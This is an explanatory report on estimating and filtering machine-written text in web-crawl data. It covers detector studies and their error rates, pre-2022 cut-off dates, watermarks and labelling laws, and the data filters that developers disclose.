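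The disagreement over English-only pages is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% are machine-written, more than three times the roughly 10% from Bestvater and colleagues, although both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages from almost the same month. Visokay and colleagues corrected for machine-written pages that the detector missed, estimating that it catches 72.5% of fully machine-written English text. Applying that rate to the other study, with its 1% false-positive rate, gives (10 − 1) / (72.5 − 1), or about 13%, so the correction explains little of the gap.

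The rest may come from how the researchers prepared the pages. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and skipped pages where it was shorter than 500 characters. Bestvater and colleagues gave the detector all the text on the page, so menus and footers could have made a machine-written article harder to detect. They checked 62,370 pages with a commercial Pangram model and got similar totals, but the extra text could have affected both models. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the machine-written share for English could plausibly be anywhere between a tenth and a third.

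Four of the five studies in the table use a detector from one company, Pangram, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence for the trend than it looks. Pangram also gave Dolezal and colleagues a research grant, though they had already chosen its detector.

The share of AI text varies by kind of site, which may matter more to a developer than the total. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contain AI text, compared with about 6% on .edu and .gov. The share is 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% on the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses and clubs. A developer could lower the share of machine text by favouring well-connected sites, but would lose many small sites whose owners still write their own pages.

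The machine-written share of all pages is also still rising, by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Graphite finds that the share among new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. These findings can both be true, because if half of new pages are machine-written and only a quarter of all pages are, each new batch raises the overall share.

### Text from before ChatGPT

The simplest way to avoid chatbot text is to use text that is older than chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had generated some web pages, but apparently very few. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial Pangram detector on 20,100 pages archived before 2022, and it flagged two as AI-generated.

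A cut-off date keeps out most AI-generated text but also excludes newer human writing, as the wordfreq project illustrates. Robyn Speer created this free dataset of how often people use each word in many languages, and researchers used it to follow changes in slang and popular culture. Its data stop in 2021, and in September 2024 Speer announced that it would no longer be updated. Slashdot quotes the main reason: "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer also objects to generative AI itself and does not want to work on anything that people could confuse with it.

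Later evidence supports the worry about word counts. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases that models favour, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal". On pages published since ChatGPT's release, their combined frequency rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in 2026. Anyone who updated wordfreq from the open web would have recorded this rise as a change in how people write. People may have picked up some of these phrases from models, but the counts can't separate that change from the spread of model-written text. Wordfreq's old data remain a good record of the language of 2021, but they lack words coined later.

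The date on which an archive captured a text is better evidence of its age than the date printed on the page, because a publisher can put any date on a page and software often misreads the real one. He and Govindan discarded 2.5% of pages because the date was plainly wrong, such as one later than the day Common Crawl saved the page. That test can't catch a new page with an old date. A capture date is a simple attestation by the archive that the text existed on that day, and it is only as reliable as the archive's records.

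A website's age is also poor evidence that people wrote its text. He and Govindan found 2,470 mostly machine-written sites in Bing results for how-to searches, and about two-thirds of them had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some had changed owners, such as HackySackGame.com, which was an unused address in 2013 and later offered machine-written advice on injuries. Others kept their subject but switched from human writers to machine-written text. On 883 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, the Binoculars detector flagged 5.4% of the earlier pages and 65.3% of the later ones as machine-written.

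An early capture date shows only that a chatbot probably didn't write the text. Before chatbots, people were already publishing machine translations (especially in small languages) and spam. Speer described the spam in wordfreq's sources as manageable and often easy to identify, which is less true of fluent machine-generated text.

The method also discards a great deal of human writing. A page first archived in 2024 may be human-written, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of all pages online in August 2026 contained no AI text. A developer who stops at 2022 loses everything people have written since and has no account of later events.

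### What a detector leaves behind

A detector can sort the newer pages, but some machine text always gets through. Suppose half of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly removes 1% of the human ones. It removes 475 machine-written pages and 5 human ones. Of the 520 pages left, 25 are machine-written, or about 4.8%. With π, *t* and *f* again standing for the machine-written share and the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates, the general formula is:

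$$\text{machine share left} = \frac{\pi(1-t)}{\pi(1-t) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Those are good error rates for a detector that is cheap enough to run on the whole web. The other rows of the table use rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram, again with half the pages machine-written:

| | Machine pages caught | Human pages removed | Machine share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 4.8% |
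| Open Pangram, English-only pages | 72.5% | 4.5% | 22% |
| Open Pangram, other languages | 36.3% | 1% | 39% |

The 1% in the last row comes from benchmark texts. It is probably too low for real pages, since the same setting wrongly flagged 4.5% of real English pages.

Filtering tends to work less well against newer models. In April 2025, He and Govindan had a commercial website builder generate 45 sites, and their method recognised nearly all of them as machine-written. The company then overhauled its builder, and in September 2026 the method recognised none of 67 new sites. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, though there were only seven sites per model. A detector that catches no machine text but removes 1% of human pages slightly raises the share of machine text in the corpus.

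Pangram's commercial detector did much better, correctly classifying all 1,320 pages that He and Govindan gave it, but its price is an obstacle. They estimate that checking 100,000 sites, at 15 pages each, would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars. A single Common Crawl snapshot contains about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to check, which at these rates would cost more than $100 million with Pangram and about $320,000 with Binoculars. A large developer would presumably negotiate a discount or build its own detector.

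An easier improvement is to check several pages from the same site. When He and Govindan judged each site by one page, they missed 15.2% of the machine-written test sites. With 15 pages, they missed 1.5%, and false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.12%, because correct results on the other pages can outweigh a mistake on one. However, most sites have too little text for this. Only 117,069 of the roughly 1.3 million sites they sampled had 15 suitable pages. The method would also give a single label to a site where both people and models write.

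Dated archives help to measure a detector's errors, because nearly every flag on an old page is false. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. At that setting, the detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles. Visokay and colleagues likewise ran a detector on 30 snapshots from before 2022 and could see which kinds of human pages it misjudged.

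Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of old pages in English only, but 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, so a developer who relied on it would discard much of the human writing on mixed-language pages. The false flags also clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. Famous texts can be wrongly flagged too. The method of He and Govindan flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because the text appears so often in training data that models can predict it as easily as their own output.

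Short texts are also hard to classify. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of up to ten words and 18% of those with 11 to 50, so it would be a poor filter for comments and captions. People often worry that detectors misjudge those who write in a second language. The web studies can't show whether this is true because they have no information about who wrote each page.

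Wrongly flagging human text as AI-written harms the writer more than it harms a training corpus. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. A developer who dropped the same story from a corpus of billions of pages would lose almost nothing, unless the detector also flagged other writing like it.

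### Marks that AI companies add

A developer could look for a mark that the model's owner put there on purpose, instead of guessing from style. In text, this is usually a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 favoured ones, give or take seven, so a text with 140 almost certainly came from the model. The same proportion in a 20-word comment, 14 words, would mean little, since a person would use at least that many by chance about 6% of the time.

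Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the resulting dates. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones had until 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

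The European Commission announced a voluntary code in June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories combine digitally signed metadata with invisible watermarks. Plain text easily loses its metadata, so identifying AI-generated text on web pages depends largely on the watermark. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text.

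A scraper can use a watermark only if it can check it, and using a separate tool for each company would be cumbersome. The EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking and detection when the grace period ended, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also notes an exemption for tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change what the user wrote.

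California's law is less useful to anyone who collects text. SB 942 requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. AB 853, a 2025 amendment, delayed its start from January to August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

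China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. Providers must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and the rules forbid malicious removal of either. Platforms must check for the hidden label. If they find none but detect other signs of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content, so a missing label does not settle whether a person wrote it.

That caution is justified. The law firm Cobalt points out that the EU rules require no mark on content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026, which exempts nearly all the machine-written pages in the estimates above. Text from an open-weight model may also lack a watermark. Rewording a watermarked text can destroy the watermark, even if the person only wanted to improve the style. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks "easily circumvented" and suggest cryptographic proof of human authorship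 instead.

In an invented example, half of 1,000 new pages are machine-written, 60% of those come from models that add a watermark, and half of the watermarks survive. A developer who removes every page with a surviving watermark discards 150 pages. Of the remaining 850, 350 (41%) are still machine-written.

Marks could still help by covering text that a detector misses. He and Govindan's method failed on the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to mark their output in the EU, but it caught most of the sites written by DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, two open-weight models that people can run without marks. Marks may not cover everything the method misses, though, because it also missed every site written by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

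### What developers disclose about their filters

Developers' published filters mostly remove bad text rather than machine-written text. For example, the open pretraining corpus Dolma has a public filter, which He and Govindan applied to the pages in their study. It drops lines that don't end in punctuation, then rejects texts with heavy repetition, too few common English words, or too many lines that begin with bullet points or end in an ellipsis. These rules work well against link lists and old-fashioned spam, but a chatbot's article can pass because it has tidy sentences and correct punctuation. He and Govindan found 8,526 mostly machine-written sites in Common Crawl, and each had at least 15 pages that passed this filter.

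Hugging Face, which released the FineWeb corpus in 2024, looked for machine text more directly by counting telltale phrases such as "as a large language model" in each Common Crawl snapshot. The counts rose steeply from 2023. It then trained small models on separate snapshots, and those trained on the most recent ones did no worse. This is a reason not to filter out machine text, at least at the contamination levels of early 2024, which were far lower than today's.

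The Chinese developer DeepSeek has acknowledged that web pages in the pretraining data for its V3 model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add synthetic data on purpose. A developer can be open about its corpus and still have no figure for how much of it people wrote. When companies keep their corpora secret, outsiders generally can't tell whether they remove machine-written pages or have concluded that such pages are harmless.
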